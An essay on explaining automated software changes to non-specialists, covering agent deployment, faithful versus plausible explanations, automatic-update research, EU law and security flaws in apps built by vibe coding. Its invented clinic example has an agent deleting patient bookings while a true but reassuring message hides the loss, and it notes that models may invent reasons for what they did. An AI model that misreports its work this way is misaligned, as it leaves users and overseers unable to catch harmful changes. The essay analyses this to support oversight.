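# Explaining automated software changes to people who are not software specialists

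## What automated software changes are and what an explanation of one can contain

Software keeps changing after people start to use it. Its makers close security holes and add features, and someone has to adjust its settings, restore lost files and restart it when it stops. Engineers call this work maintenance. Deployment means putting a new version or configuration into use. An automated software change is a change to code, settings or stored data that a program makes in place of a person. The idea is older than today's AI. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a long line of research on software that monitors itself, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it.

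Agents have widened what such automation can do. An agent is a language model, an AI system that generates text and code, connected to tools that let it run commands and edit files. It works from a request in ordinary language, so the person asking may be a non-expert user, meaning someone who depends on or owns a piece of software but cannot judge a change by reading its code or logs. Such a user relies heavily on the information the agent provides.

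*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software who ran the platform of a healthcare practice. Agents wrote the code, other agents reviewed it, and she approved every release. She could open a new page in staging, a private test copy of the system, and see whether it worked, but she could not see whether a backup was usable. This is a single case, but in most software some effects of a change are visible on a screen and others are not.

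### One change from request to live system

The following example is invented. The owner of a small clinic asks an agent to add text-message reminders to the booking system.

The agent starts with the edit. It finds that the system keeps appointments in a database table, which works much like a spreadsheet with one row for each booking. The table has no column for a mobile number or for a patient's consent to receive texts. The agent writes a change that deletes the table and creates a new, empty one with the same name and the two extra columns. An engineer would normally add the columns to the existing table, which keeps the existing bookings.

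The tests run next, in staging. They are small programs that check whether the software behaves as expected, using a few made-up appointments that the test program enters again for each run. They check that a reminder goes out, but none of them checks that old bookings survive, so every test passes.

Deployment then moves the change into production, the live system used for real patients, where engineers monitor it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on language models in IT operations, sort monitoring data into metrics (measurements such as memory use), logs (records of events) and traces (the path of one request through the system). At the clinic, all three could look normal, because an empty table responds quickly and produces no error. The missing bookings are a silent defect, a fault that causes no visible failure and passes the available checks.

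The last step is repair or rollback, which means returning software or data to an earlier saved state. The clinic can restore the old code in minutes because the old version still exists. It can recover the deleted rows only if someone saved a copy, and only as they were when the copy was made.

Software companies put a reviewer into this sequence. In a walkthrough by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, a coding agent receives a repair plan, edits the code on a separate branch and opens a pull request, a formal proposal to merge the edit into the main version. A developer reads the pull request, and once they approve and merge it, a pipeline (a fixed series of automated steps) deploys the change. The clinic owner has the same role as that developer and the same button to press, but cannot read the pull request.

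### Which steps agents take in 2026

Agents have gone furthest in editing code. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). Respondents estimated that agents wrote about 47 percent of their code in full. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code by April 2026 and engineers approved it. The two figures measure different things.

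People have handed over less control of releases than of patching and testing. In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) distinguish work inside the pipeline, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test, from authority over the pipeline's rules, such as who must approve a release and what triggers a rollback. In the research prototypes and commercial products they examined, agents wrote patches and reran tests, but none could change the rules without human approval.

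Recent papers disagree on whether a person should still read each change. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents can meet every goal of human review and already review routine changes in industry, with people overseeing only at the margins. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) argues that a generated patch, a passing test log or an agent's own review does not amount to an authorised release. Practice in 2026 falls between these positions. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 60 percent of 1,100 developers and other professionals blocked agents from making system changes without approval. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports on an August survey of 140 self-selected respondents. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32 percent already let some low-risk changes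 into production without human review, while 42 percent expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future. Among respondents whose organisations test AI features before release, 61 percent had seen at least one such feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year, which is a reason for caution.

Products for running live systems differ in the role they give a person. AWS's Ops Agent proposes an operation, its target and the steps for reversing it, and runs nothing until someone approves. According to AWS's *What's new*, actions that create or modify anything are off by default, and the system records who gave each approval.

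Microsoft's *Run modes*, the documentation for a comparable agent, describes two settings. In Review mode the agent asks before it changes cloud infrastructure, while in Autonomous mode it acts and then reports. Review is the default except for incident response plans and scheduled tasks, which default to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but whoever writes the plan has to select it.

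In another arrangement, software does the approver's job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, on most subscriptions, the company's coding agent would stop requesting the user's approval for each action. Instead, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to requesting approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

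A non-expert user may see an explanation before or after an agent acts. An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse an action before it runs. A completion report describes what the agent did once it has finished, when the user can no longer prevent it. The two can be worded almost identically.

### Five questions an explanation can answer

People who ask for an explanation of a software change may have any of five questions. For the clinic's change, four of these have definite answers.

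| Question | Answer at the clinic | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | The agent replaced the appointments table with an empty one | Read the code of the change, or the log of executed commands |
| Why was it needed? | The old table had no place for mobile numbers or consent | Look at the old table |
| What will it do to the user? | Existing bookings disappear | Run the change on a copy of the real data |
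| Can it be undone? | Only as far back as the last usable backup | Restore the backup in staging |
| How did the model come to choose it? | Unknown | Run experiments on the model, or study its internal computation |

The first four questions concern the software. Their answers would be the same if a human contractor had written the same change, and a competent engineer could answer them without knowing who wrote it. Only the fifth answer would differ, because it concerns the model. Inspecting the database cannot show why the model deleted the table when it could have added two columns.

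The second and fifth questions are easy to confuse because people ask both with the word "why". The clinic's need for reminders justifies adding two columns, but not the deletion. An agent that answers "because you asked for reminders" gives a true reason for the request but doesn't explain the deletion, which causes the damage.

Microsoft's documentation includes sample messages that show how much a short explanation can cover. In the sample for Review mode, the agent reports that a web service is slow because of high memory usage, proposes to restart it and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. This covers what will change, why, and what users will notice, but not whether anything could go wrong that a second restart would not fix, or why the agent proposes a restart instead of finding out what is using the memory. In the shorter sample for Autonomous mode, the agent reports that the service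 was slow, that it restarted the service and that memory usage is normal. It does not mention the downtime, which has already happened by then. That service is a staging copy, where an interruption does little harm, but the omission would matter more at a clinic during opening hours.

An explanation should include whether the change can be undone, because that determines how much harm a mistake does. When Anthropic graded harmful actions by its coding agent on a scale from 0 to 10, a fully reversible action, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0, and deleting rows from a production database scored 7. The clinic's change would score close to 7, though a person could describe it as mildly as overwriting a scratch file.

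The fifth question also has a practical use. If an agent deleted a table because it misread the request, clearer instructions may prevent a repeat. If it did so because it habitually rebuilds tables, the next change carries the same risk. A reviewer could ask a human author which it was. *Agentic process evidence* points out that software companies built their controls around an author who remained available for questions, whereas an agent's session ends. A user can still ask a model for its reasons, and it will produce some, but they may not be the real ones.

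### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning, so that it sounds right to its reader. It calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning, so that it names what actually produced the decision.

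An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In an example that Agarwal and colleagues reproduce, a model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer David Silva taking a throw-in was believable. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the experimenters swapped the labels, so that B meant "implausible", the model chose B again and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Each explanation sounds sensible by itself, but together they suggest that the position of the answer influenced the model, which neither explanation mentions. One pair of answers is weak evidence, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, but larger experiments have found the same kind of gap between a model's explanation and what influenced its answer.

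An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. If position really had decided the model's choice, the explanation "I chose B because it was the second option" would be faithful, but most readers would find it absurd. Faithful explanations can also fail to convince because nobody outside the field can follow them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an explanation may reflect a model's decision process and still be too technical to use.

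How plausible an explanation seems depends on who reads it. A patient may find a diagnosis convincing because it contains medical terms, while a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning. Similarly, jargon in a message about a database could convince a clinic owner even if the reasoning is flawed.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strong for software changes. Faithfulness concerns the fifth question, while answers to the first four need to be true of the software. A clinic owner who correctly learns that a change will erase the bookings can safely refuse it, whatever led the model to propose it. A single message can be true of the software and still be unfaithful, because an agent may describe accurately what it did and then invent a reason for doing it.

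### Understanding, trust and oversight

Even a true explanation can have different effects on a reader's understanding, trust and oversight. Understanding is the ability to say what a change will do, trust is the willingness to let it go ahead, and oversight is the ability to notice a wrong change and stop or reverse it.

A person can have any of these without the others. Someone who reads a clear report that a table has been deleted understands the change but can no longer prevent it. Someone who approves whatever the agent proposes has trust but little of the others. If the proposal is wrong, approving it is overreliance, which means accepting an automated decision that a person should have rejected. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that persuasive explanations may encourage overreliance by making errors harder to detect.

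The operator in the study by Ferris and Bonilla shows that oversight does not require reading code. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had agents deliberately recreate a known failure and confirm that the matching test failed. She also kept the final decision on every release. Her checks were imperfect, and several monitors gave falsely reassuring results, but she had ways of checking an agent's work that did not depend on the agent's own description of it.

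Trust often grows from experience with the agent instead. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes developers at one company who began by confirming every file edit and command, then let the agent run with fewer interruptions as their confidence grew. Microsoft advises customers to watch an agent's proposals for two to four weeks and to automate the kinds they consistently approve. That is reasonable advice for engineers, who can judge the proposals they approve. If a clinic owner approves everything for a month because nothing looks wrong, those approvals are much weaker evidence that the agent is reliable.

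### Three explanations of the clinic's change

Suppose the clinic's agent has finished testing and asks the owner to approve the deployment. It is Thursday, and the last backup ran on Sunday night. The agent could describe the change in any of these invented messages.

A technical explanation:

> Migration 0042 runs DROP TABLE appointments, then CREATE TABLE appointments with the new columns mobile_number (varchar) and sms_consent (boolean, default false). The reminder job reads both columns. All 38 tests pass in staging.

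A reassuring explanation:

> I've prepared an update to your booking system so it can send text reminders. The update passed all its tests. Once you approve it, you can switch reminders on today.

An explanation that states the consequence:

> If you approve this, the system will erase every appointment it now holds, including 412 that have not taken place yet. The last backup is from Sunday night, and it does not contain bookings made since then. I can also add reminders without erasing anything.

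The technical message describes the change most exactly, and an engineer would stop at "DROP TABLE", the command that deletes a table and everything in it. The owner could look the phrase up or forward the message to someone who knows it. An owner who does neither will understand only "all 38 tests pass", the part with the least information about the bookings.

Everything in the reassuring message is true. The owner could ask to see the test results or try a reminder in staging, and both checks would succeed. They would make the message more convincing, but the appointments would be in as much danger as before, because the message gives the owner no reason to look at the bookings.

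The third message lets the owner do more. The owner can compare the number 412 with the clinic's own calendar. The owner can also ask the agent to restore Sunday's backup in staging, where the owner can look for a patient who booked last week. This test is worth doing because Ferris and Bonilla recorded failures in which monitors confirmed steps in the backup process without establishing that a usable backup existed. The owner can also refuse the change and ask for the version that erases nothing. All this depends on the agent having recognised the consequence. An agent that had overlooked the existing bookings could send the reassuring message without intending to mislead.

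None of the three messages answers the fifth question. The agent could add to any of them that it rebuilt the table "to keep the data structure clean". The owner would probably find that sensible but could not check whether it was the actual reason.

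## Automatic updates: what users understood about changes they did not choose

The clinic owner at least received a message before the change went live. Most people are familiar with a kind of change that comes with less notice, in which a phone or laptop downloads a new version overnight and starts using it. Researchers have studied these automatic updates for longer than any other software change made on a lay person's behalf.

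In most of the cases studied, people at a software company wrote the update and a fixed rule on the device determined when to install it, with no language model involved. Such updates are easier to explain than an agent's change because the fifth question, how the program came to its choice, has a short answer that anyone could look up. Many users still misunderstood what their computers were doing.

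### What Windows did and what its users believed

By default, Windows 7 checked for updates, downloaded them, scheduled their installation for 3 a.m. the next day and showed a brief notice in the corner of the screen. The user could install them by hand before then. At 3 a.m., Windows installed any that remained, or did so when the computer next came on if it was off. If an update needed a restart, a ten-minute countdown appeared. The user could postpone the restart for up to four hours at a time but could not cancel it.

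In *Out of the Loop*, Wash, Rader and colleagues (2014) compared this rule with what people believed about it. They recruited 37 graduate students at an American university, none of whom studied mathematics or engineering or had formal training in managing computers. Each student brought in a laptop running Windows 7. The researchers interviewed and surveyed the students about updates while a script copied each laptop's update settings and logs, which went back six months on average.

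Twenty-eight of the 37 users were wrong about either the update setting or when updates were installed. The users' answers about the setting alone compared with the actual settings on their computers as follows.

| What the participant believed | What the computer was set to do | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Windows installs updates automatically | The same | 8 |
| Windows announces updates and waits | The same, because the participant had changed the setting | 4 |
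| Windows announces updates and waits | Install automatically | 14 |
| Windows downloads updates, then asks before installing | Install automatically | 5 |
| Automatic updates are off | Install automatically | 4 |
| Automatic updates are on | Nothing, unless someone ran the updater by hand | 2 |

The most common mistake, made by fourteen people, was to read the notice about new updates as a request and conclude that Windows would do nothing until they responded. One of them said that Windows usually prompted him, "but I don't know if that means auto-update or not." The two people in the last row were at greater risk because they wrongly believed that their computers were receiving security fixes.

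Participants' accounts of their own habits also differed from the logs. Of the 22 who wanted to install updates at a convenient moment, eight did, eight kept putting it off until Windows installed the updates for them, and six interrupted their work to install them straight away. Wash and colleagues point out that these people had misjudged their own behaviour rather than misunderstood the computer. A better description of Windows would not necessarily correct that.

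The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the version of Windows is long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to users today. The comparison with logs is still valuable because a survey alone would not have revealed that 14 people who said they decided when to install updates had computers set to install them anyway.

### How automation removes the chance to learn

Wash and colleagues suggest that the automation itself caused much of the confusion. People learn how a system works partly by making decisions about it, seeing what happens, and sometimes looking for advice before deciding again. Because Windows automated most decisions about updates, users lost most of their chances to learn this way. They still had to decide, with little practice, whether to restart in the middle of an essay or avoid an update with a known fault.

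The design also made it hard to learn by exploring. Microsoft had put the settings where few people would find them, to discourage users from turning updates off. One participant, Will, believed he had turned them off because they slowed his computer "to a crawl", but his laptop still had the default setting and every available update installed.

The researchers offer this mechanism as speculation, and their study could not test it because it had no comparison group of people who made more decisions. The data are consistent with the idea but don't confirm it. All four people who had correctly changed the setting to "announce and wait" understood what it did, but perhaps only people who already understood updates could find the setting. The five who thought that Windows asked before installing complicate the idea. They often installed updates promptly by hand, so they rarely saw the automatic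 installation at 3 a.m., and their experience led them to the wrong conclusion about that stage.

Users who had control over updates also did not always understand how they worked, or the reverse. Brittany wrongly believed that Windows only notified her about updates, yet she installed nearly all of them by hand at convenient times, as she wished. Rachel knew exactly what Windows did and felt that it was forcing updates on her. An accurate explanation would have changed little for either of them, because Brittany already had what she wanted and Rachel needed a usable way to refuse or delay updates.

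### What people did when they could refuse

Other programs on the same computers did ask before updating, and people often refused. *Betrayed by Updates* (Vaniea, Rader and Wash, 2014) describes their reasons. It also reports interviews with 37 graduate students, with the same ages and the same numbers of men and women, so the two papers apparently describe the same people and are not independent evidence.

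Some participants refused updates because an earlier one had changed something they relied on. Version 11 of iTunes, Apple's music program, removed a permanent sidebar, and people who had installed it without warning of the change became wary of every later iTunes update. One woman could no longer manage the songs on her old iPod and stopped updating iTunes altogether. None of them connected this decision with security. But the iTunes store displayed web pages, and version 10.7 had closed 163 security holes, most of them in the part of the program that displayed those pages. Before that update, clicking a malicious link could have let an attacker install software on the computer.

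Others refused updates because they did not know what a program was for. Java runs in the background so that other programs can work, and few people open it. Its makers released four security updates within six weeks in early 2013, shortly before the interviews. Participants saw only repeated interruptions, which led to an early form of the fatigue that agents' approval prompts can cause. Some searched online for advice and found one forum recommending regular updates and another recommending removing Java completely.

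A third group saw no reason to change software that worked. One man could not imagine how an update could improve Adobe Reader, which displays PDF documents. At the time, document viewers were the third most common way for attackers to get into Windows computers.

Users who refused updates were being fairly sensible, given what they knew. Vaniea and colleagues observe that most updates came with little or no information about what would happen after a user clicked "Install". Users could accept blindly, spend time on research or decline, and declining seemed the least risky. Because they didn't know what an update would do to them, they relied on what the last one had done, so a bad experience with a redesigned menu led them to reject unrelated security fixes.

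For *Tales of Software Updates*, Vaniea and Rashidi later collected contrasting stories about updates from 307 survey respondents. They divided updating into six stages, beginning with awareness that an update exists. They too describe people avoiding updates that might bring unwanted changes. Such stories show which experiences people remember, but are weaker evidence of how often people refuse updates.

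### What release notes and notices contain

Release notes, the short texts that developers publish with a new version, are the obvious place to explain a change, but in app stores they often contain little information. For *An Empirical Study on Release Notes Patterns of Popular Apps*, Yang, Hassan and colleagues collected the notes for 69,851 releases of 2,232 popular free apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. In 59 percent of the apps they could classify, developers tended to reuse earlier notes. The clothing retailer Old Navy, for example, published five releases in a row with the text "GUI enhancements and minor fixes" (the GUI, or graphical interface, is the part of the app on the screen).

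The researchers also sorted the apps into six groups by the length of their notes and how often the wording changed, then read 559 notes by hand. Between 21 and 56 percent of the notes in each group mentioned unspecified bug fixes, and at most 8 percent mentioned permissions or security. Some of the releases may have contained no security fix, so the second figure does not measure how much developers left out. Apps with longer notes had higher user ratings, but this may be because careful developers produce both better apps and better notes.

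Some users want more information. One reviewer complained that with such notes "it's anyone's guess if any particular issue has been addressed". Developers surveyed by Yang and colleagues seem to agree in principle. Of the 102 who responded, 90 percent considered it useful to notify users of changes.

According to heise online's *(Un)voluntarily funny*, Apple requires developers to describe new features clearly but lets them describe simple bug fixes, security updates and performance improvements in general terms. Vague security notes can protect users, since a detailed description can help attackers find devices that still have the flaw. But the rule also means that the updates people most need to install can look less important than the others.

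Notes for other programmers are fuller but still incomplete. *Establishing Traceability Links between Release Notes & Software Artifacts* (Nath, Roy and Jahan, 2025) examined release notes from ten popular open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Of these notes, 55 percent described only what had changed, 21 percent also explained why, 13 percent also explained how the developers had made the change, and 11 percent contained all three. These categories cover the first two of the five questions, but not whether a note explained how the change would affect readers or how to undo it. Notes can also leave out much of what changed. *SmartNote* (2025), which presents a tool that writes release notes with a language model, cites earlier research in which most notes listed between 6 and 26 percent of the issues a release addressed.

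In *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes* (2025), 130 participants rated security notices that a language model had written at several levels of difficulty. Participants at all levels of technical skill rated notices of intermediate difficulty highest, both for clarity and for motivating them to act. The simplest notices worked better when they were longer, while the most technical ones did slightly better when they were short. However, participants only rated the notices and did not have to protect a real home. As with the reassuring message at the clinic, a notice can score well on clarity and motivation even if it recommends the wrong action.

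Developers can also show people the change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tested this with a simple game in which a software agent moved around a board. After each update to the agent, one group read a text notice that it had changed, while other groups watched the old and new versions side by side. For one of these groups, the researchers chose the board on which the two versions differed most. A phone maker could preview a redesigned menu in the same way. A preview would help little with a security fix, because the phone looks the same before and after.

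These notices also depend on readers recognising that they have a decision to make. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) examined how adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities dealt with security and privacy notifications during everyday tasks. Participants often treated a notification as the next step in the task and chose whichever option seemed to let them continue, even when the design did not steer them towards a particular button. Earlier research found the same habit among users in general, mainly with requests to accept cookies. If people treat update prompts this way too, better wording will help only those who stop to read it.

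### The case for not asking

A strong counterargument is that people may be safer if nobody asks them before installing an update. Attackers mostly use security holes that an update already fixes, and attacks multiply once a hole becomes public, so each day of delay carries a risk. Installing the fix automatically protects even users who understand none of this.

The best evidence comes from Windows XP. Microsoft made automatic installation the default in Service Pack 2, a large 2004 update. Research that Wash and colleagues cite found that 90 percent of computers with Service Pack 2 had every available update, compared with 5 percent of those still on Service Pack 1. Some of this gap probably reflects differences between the users, since anyone still on Service Pack 1 had already passed over one major update, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

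The researchers compared what each of the 37 students intended with what the computer had done, and counted faster installation as more secure. The two did not match for 21 students. Twelve of them had safer computers than they intended, for example because they had tried and failed to turn updates off, and nine had less safe ones. If Microsoft had made the settings clear enough for everyone to get what they wanted, more of these students would have lost protection than gained it. The sample is too small to show which group is larger among users in general, but it shows that clearer controls can make some people less safe.

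This way of counting leaves out the harm updates do. A person who loses the use of an old iPod, or has to restart in the middle of a deadline, has a real complaint even if the computer is more secure. New versions also contain new faults. At a meeting on software supply chains described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), one participant explained a recent refinement of automatic patching. The customer waits between a day and several weeks before applying a supplier's update, so that the supplier can fix a bad release first. This is also a fixed rule, and it protects people without requiring them to judge each update, but it works only if others install the update earlier and find the faults.

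The argument for automation is strongest for security fixes from a large company. Nearly every device owner wants the flaw fixed, and the same update goes to so many machines that faults in it are found quickly. An agent's change to one clinic's database lacks both advantages, because whether it is acceptable depends on what the clinic keeps there, and no other customer will have tried it first.

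### What makers must tell users under EU law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires makers of "products with digital elements" to turn on automatic security updates by default, where such updates are applicable. These products include phones, smart locks, baby monitors and commercially supplied software. Makers must also notify users of available updates, let them postpone an update temporarily, and provide a clear and easy way to opt out. The instructions must explain how to turn automatic installation off. The Act's preamble exempts products for which users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, such as equipment for industrial networks.

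Each security update must come with an advisory message giving users the relevant information, including anything they should do. Once an update is available, the maker must also publish a description of the security flaw, the products affected, its impact and its severity. The maker may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update, if it can justify the delay on security grounds. The instructions must be clear, be in a language users easily understand, and include the date on which security support ends. Support must last at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time.

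One provision addresses the trouble with iTunes by requiring makers, where technically feasible, to deliver security updates separately from updates that change what the product does. Someone who dislikes a new menu could then refuse it and still receive the security fixes. Vaniea and colleagues had proposed this separation ten years earlier but warned that it would help only if users could tell the two kinds of update apart.

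The Act requires much less when an update changes features. The duty to send an advisory message applies to security updates, so a maker could still describe a redesigned menu as "minor improvements". The Act's essential requirements include a way to reset a product to its original state but not a way to return to the previous version, and a user who regrets an update may find a full reset worse than the update.

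Most of these duties are not yet in force. The main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, from July 2026. These obligations cover products already on the market by then only if the maker later modifies them substantially. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and holes that attackers are exploiting to public authorities, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The Act's preamble adds that makers should also tell users about severe incidents and how to limit the damage.

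The Act regulates companies that put products on the market. A clinic that has an agent change its own booking system, for its own use, is not putting a product on the market, so the Act would probably not require any message about that change.

Two other European laws contain rights to an explanation, but they seldom cover such changes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has rules on automated decisions, which apply when software alone makes a decision about a person that has legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. The EU's AI Act gives a right to an explanation to people seriously affected by decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk AI systems. Installing a patch or rebuilding a table is normally a decision about software, not a particular person, so neither right usually applies, even if someone later loses an appointment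 because of it.

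## Apps built by people who do not program: deployment steps left unexplained

Engineers at a software company build and test an update before users receive it. Many people now use software that no engineer has looked at, because they described it to an agent and published the result themselves. These non-experts are both users and makers, and they don't know all the duties that come with making software.

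People call this practice vibe coding, a term that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to judging software by running it, without reading the code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) uses it more broadly, to include professionals who use coding agents as well as non-programmers who use conversational platforms such as Bolt and Replit.

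On one of these platforms, someone might type "make a booking page for my dog-grooming business". The agent writes the code and the platform runs it as a preview. The person tries the page, types corrections and tries again. When it looks right, they click "Publish" and the platform puts the app at a web address. The page often uses a database, and perhaps another company's service, such as card payments. The agent can set these up too, and the person may never see how. In early 2026, Lovable, one of these platforms, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new apps a day (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*).

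### Who the builders are

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and could infer the person's occupation in about 70 percent of sessions, using clues such as file names and vocabulary.

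In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached "verified success" 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. Including partial successes, the figures were 89 and 88 percent. Verified success meant the model judged that the person had achieved their aim and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's own confirmation.

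That measure is poorly suited to detecting missed steps. A session could count as a success because the page works and the user says thank you, even if every visitor can download the customer list. Some people outside software occupations also program, including many scientists.

Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice reached verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for those rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic counts an accountant who has never used the programming language Python as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce. This expertise helps with the parts of an app that its owner can see, but an accountant who spots a wrong total has no particular reason to know where the app keeps its passwords. The agent usually decides that, since people made only 20 percent of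 the decisions about how to do the work, compared with about 70 percent of those about what to do.

### What builders check

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software this way: 54 with no programming training, 54 novices and 54 professionals. The typical respondent in each group agreed that the code was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and that it sometimes looked correct but behaved incorrectly when run.

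Non-developers and professionals differed more in how they dealt with faults. Non-developers were more likely to type a new request instead of looking for the error themselves, and more likely to give up because they could not understand the code. About 45 percent of professionals said they always checked code before using it. The only people who said they never checked were non-developers.

Fawzy and colleagues call this a possible "perception-action gap", in which people at every level know that the code can be wrong, but their ability to act on that depends on experience. They offer this as a hypothesis because respondents reported their own behaviour and were not observed. Some results fit it less well. The typical respondent in all three groups claimed to test or review code carefully, though people may mean different things by this, since someone who cannot read code can only check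 it by using the app. Once the researchers controlled for how much people used these tools and how much they coded without them, group no longer predicted how often people checked. People who spent more hours coding without AI checked more often.

The questions about code quality also did not cover particular risks, such as exposed data. A builder can agree that AI-written code hides deeper problems without knowing which problems to look for. When the researchers asked what would make the code safer to use or trust, participants requested clear explanations and automatic warnings. One wanted tools that "give reasons for the code as we go."

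### Flaws in published apps

To examine the apps themselves, Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where people store and share code, for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in projects. They kept the 9,041 apps that AI had started and for which it had written at least 90 percent of the code. These included 984 live web apps, from which they picked 200 at random.

Two AI agents audited each app, each using two different sets of security instructions. Another agent tested whether the suspected flaws were real, partly by sending harmless probes to the live sites. Two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining suspected flaws and counted one only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it. They found 1,186 flaws in 182 of the 200 apps and rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity. The most common type, present in 64 percent of the apps, let people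 see or do things they should not. Two outside specialists reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing the results and found nothing that the audit had missed.

These numbers do not show that agents do worse than people, because nobody audited a matching set of human-written apps. The sample also covers only projects with public code. The researchers selected projects by the tool used, not by the builder's skill, so some builders were probably experienced programmers.

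The researchers then traced how each flaw arose. More than half, 658, came from security requirements that the user had not stated, such as checking on the server whether a visitor has permission. Omitting these requirements often made no visible difference. In 50 cases, the code contained a note to finish something later, but nobody did. One live app let in anyone who entered a registered email address, because the password check was still only a note.

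In 72 cases, or 6 percent, the app was safe only if the user took a further step when publishing or maintaining it, such as replacing a default password or updating a component with a known fault. In one project, the agent wrote a feature that saved the database to backup files and assumed that the user would keep those files out of the public copy of the project. The user uploaded everything, including names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. The researchers rated two-thirds of the 72 flaws high or critical.

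Such steps may be routine for an experienced developer, which is presumably why the agents left them out. The researchers studied the code and its history but did not interview the builders, so some builders may have known about the step and forgotten it. Even so, an explanation could have helped most directly with this small group of flaws, because the user had to do the remaining work.

### A secret key, step by step

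Suppose the clinic owner from the earlier example connects the new reminders to a text-messaging company. The company issues a key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who has it can send messages at the clinic's expense.

The owner pastes the key into the chat, and the agent saves it in a settings file called `.env`, which the app reads whenever it sends a reminder. Programmers routinely do this, and it is reasonably safe as long as the file stays private. The agent assumes the owner will add the file's name to a list called `.gitignore`. Git, the program that records each version of a project, leaves out files on that list unless it has already started recording them.

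A month later, the owner wants a friend to help with the app and uploads it to GitHub as a public project. The upload includes the key because nobody has added `.env` to the list. Strangers run programs that search GitHub for keys, and a stranger who finds this one could be sending messages from the clinic's account within hours.

The owner sees the same thing wherever the key is.

| Where the key is | What the owner sees | Who can read the key |
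|---|---|---|
| In the code of the web page | Reminders arrive | Every visitor |
| In `.env`, uploaded to a public project | Reminders arrive | Anyone who finds the project |
| In `.env`, left out of uploads | Reminders arrive | People with access to the clinic's own copy |
| In the platform's protected store for secrets | Reminders arrive | The app's server and whoever manages the store |

The owner therefore cannot discover the problem with the key by testing the app, and the fix is not obvious either. The owner has to cancel the key with the messaging company, because Git keeps earlier versions of the file even after it is deleted from GitHub. The owner then has to create a new key and give it to the app, or the reminders will stop.

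Leaks like this can last a long time. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 working keys to 14 popular services that had been exposed on the web for an average of 12 months. About half disappeared within two weeks of being reported, which suggests that many owners had not known about the leak and were willing to act once told. Professional developers also expose keys, often for convenience.

Exposed keys also contributed to the shutdown of Enrichlead, a paid service for finding sales leads. In March 2025 its founder, who was not a programmer, advertised that he had built it with the coding tool Cursor and "zero hand written code". Michels and colleagues recount that within 48 hours people were exploiting keys in the code that visitors' browsers download, and bypassing the payment page. The founder soon shut the service down.

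Hours before the shutdown, Indie Hackers' *Vibe coding has a security problem* gave other non-programmers a one-sentence request to paste into Cursor, asking it to keep keys out of public code. Sending it takes no skill, and the founder could have done so on the first day if he had known to ask.

Databases can fail in the same way. Many need a rule for each table that determines which users may see which rows. In 2025, employees of Replit found 170 vulnerable sites that people had built with its competitor Lovable. Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* reports that the first site exposed the email addresses of about 500 people because its database was configured wrongly. Lovable connected its users to another company's database service, so the builder would have had to know that the two needed to be configured together.

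### Questions nobody knows to ask

An agent can answer almost any question about the software it has written, but the user has to know what to ask. If the clinic owner asked whether uploading the project would reveal the key, a competent agent would say yes. To ask that, the owner would have to suspect that a settings file could matter, that the upload would include it and that strangers might look for it, and an owner who suspected all that would hardly need the explanation. Recreating a known failure, as the operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study did, also depends on someone already knowing about the failure.

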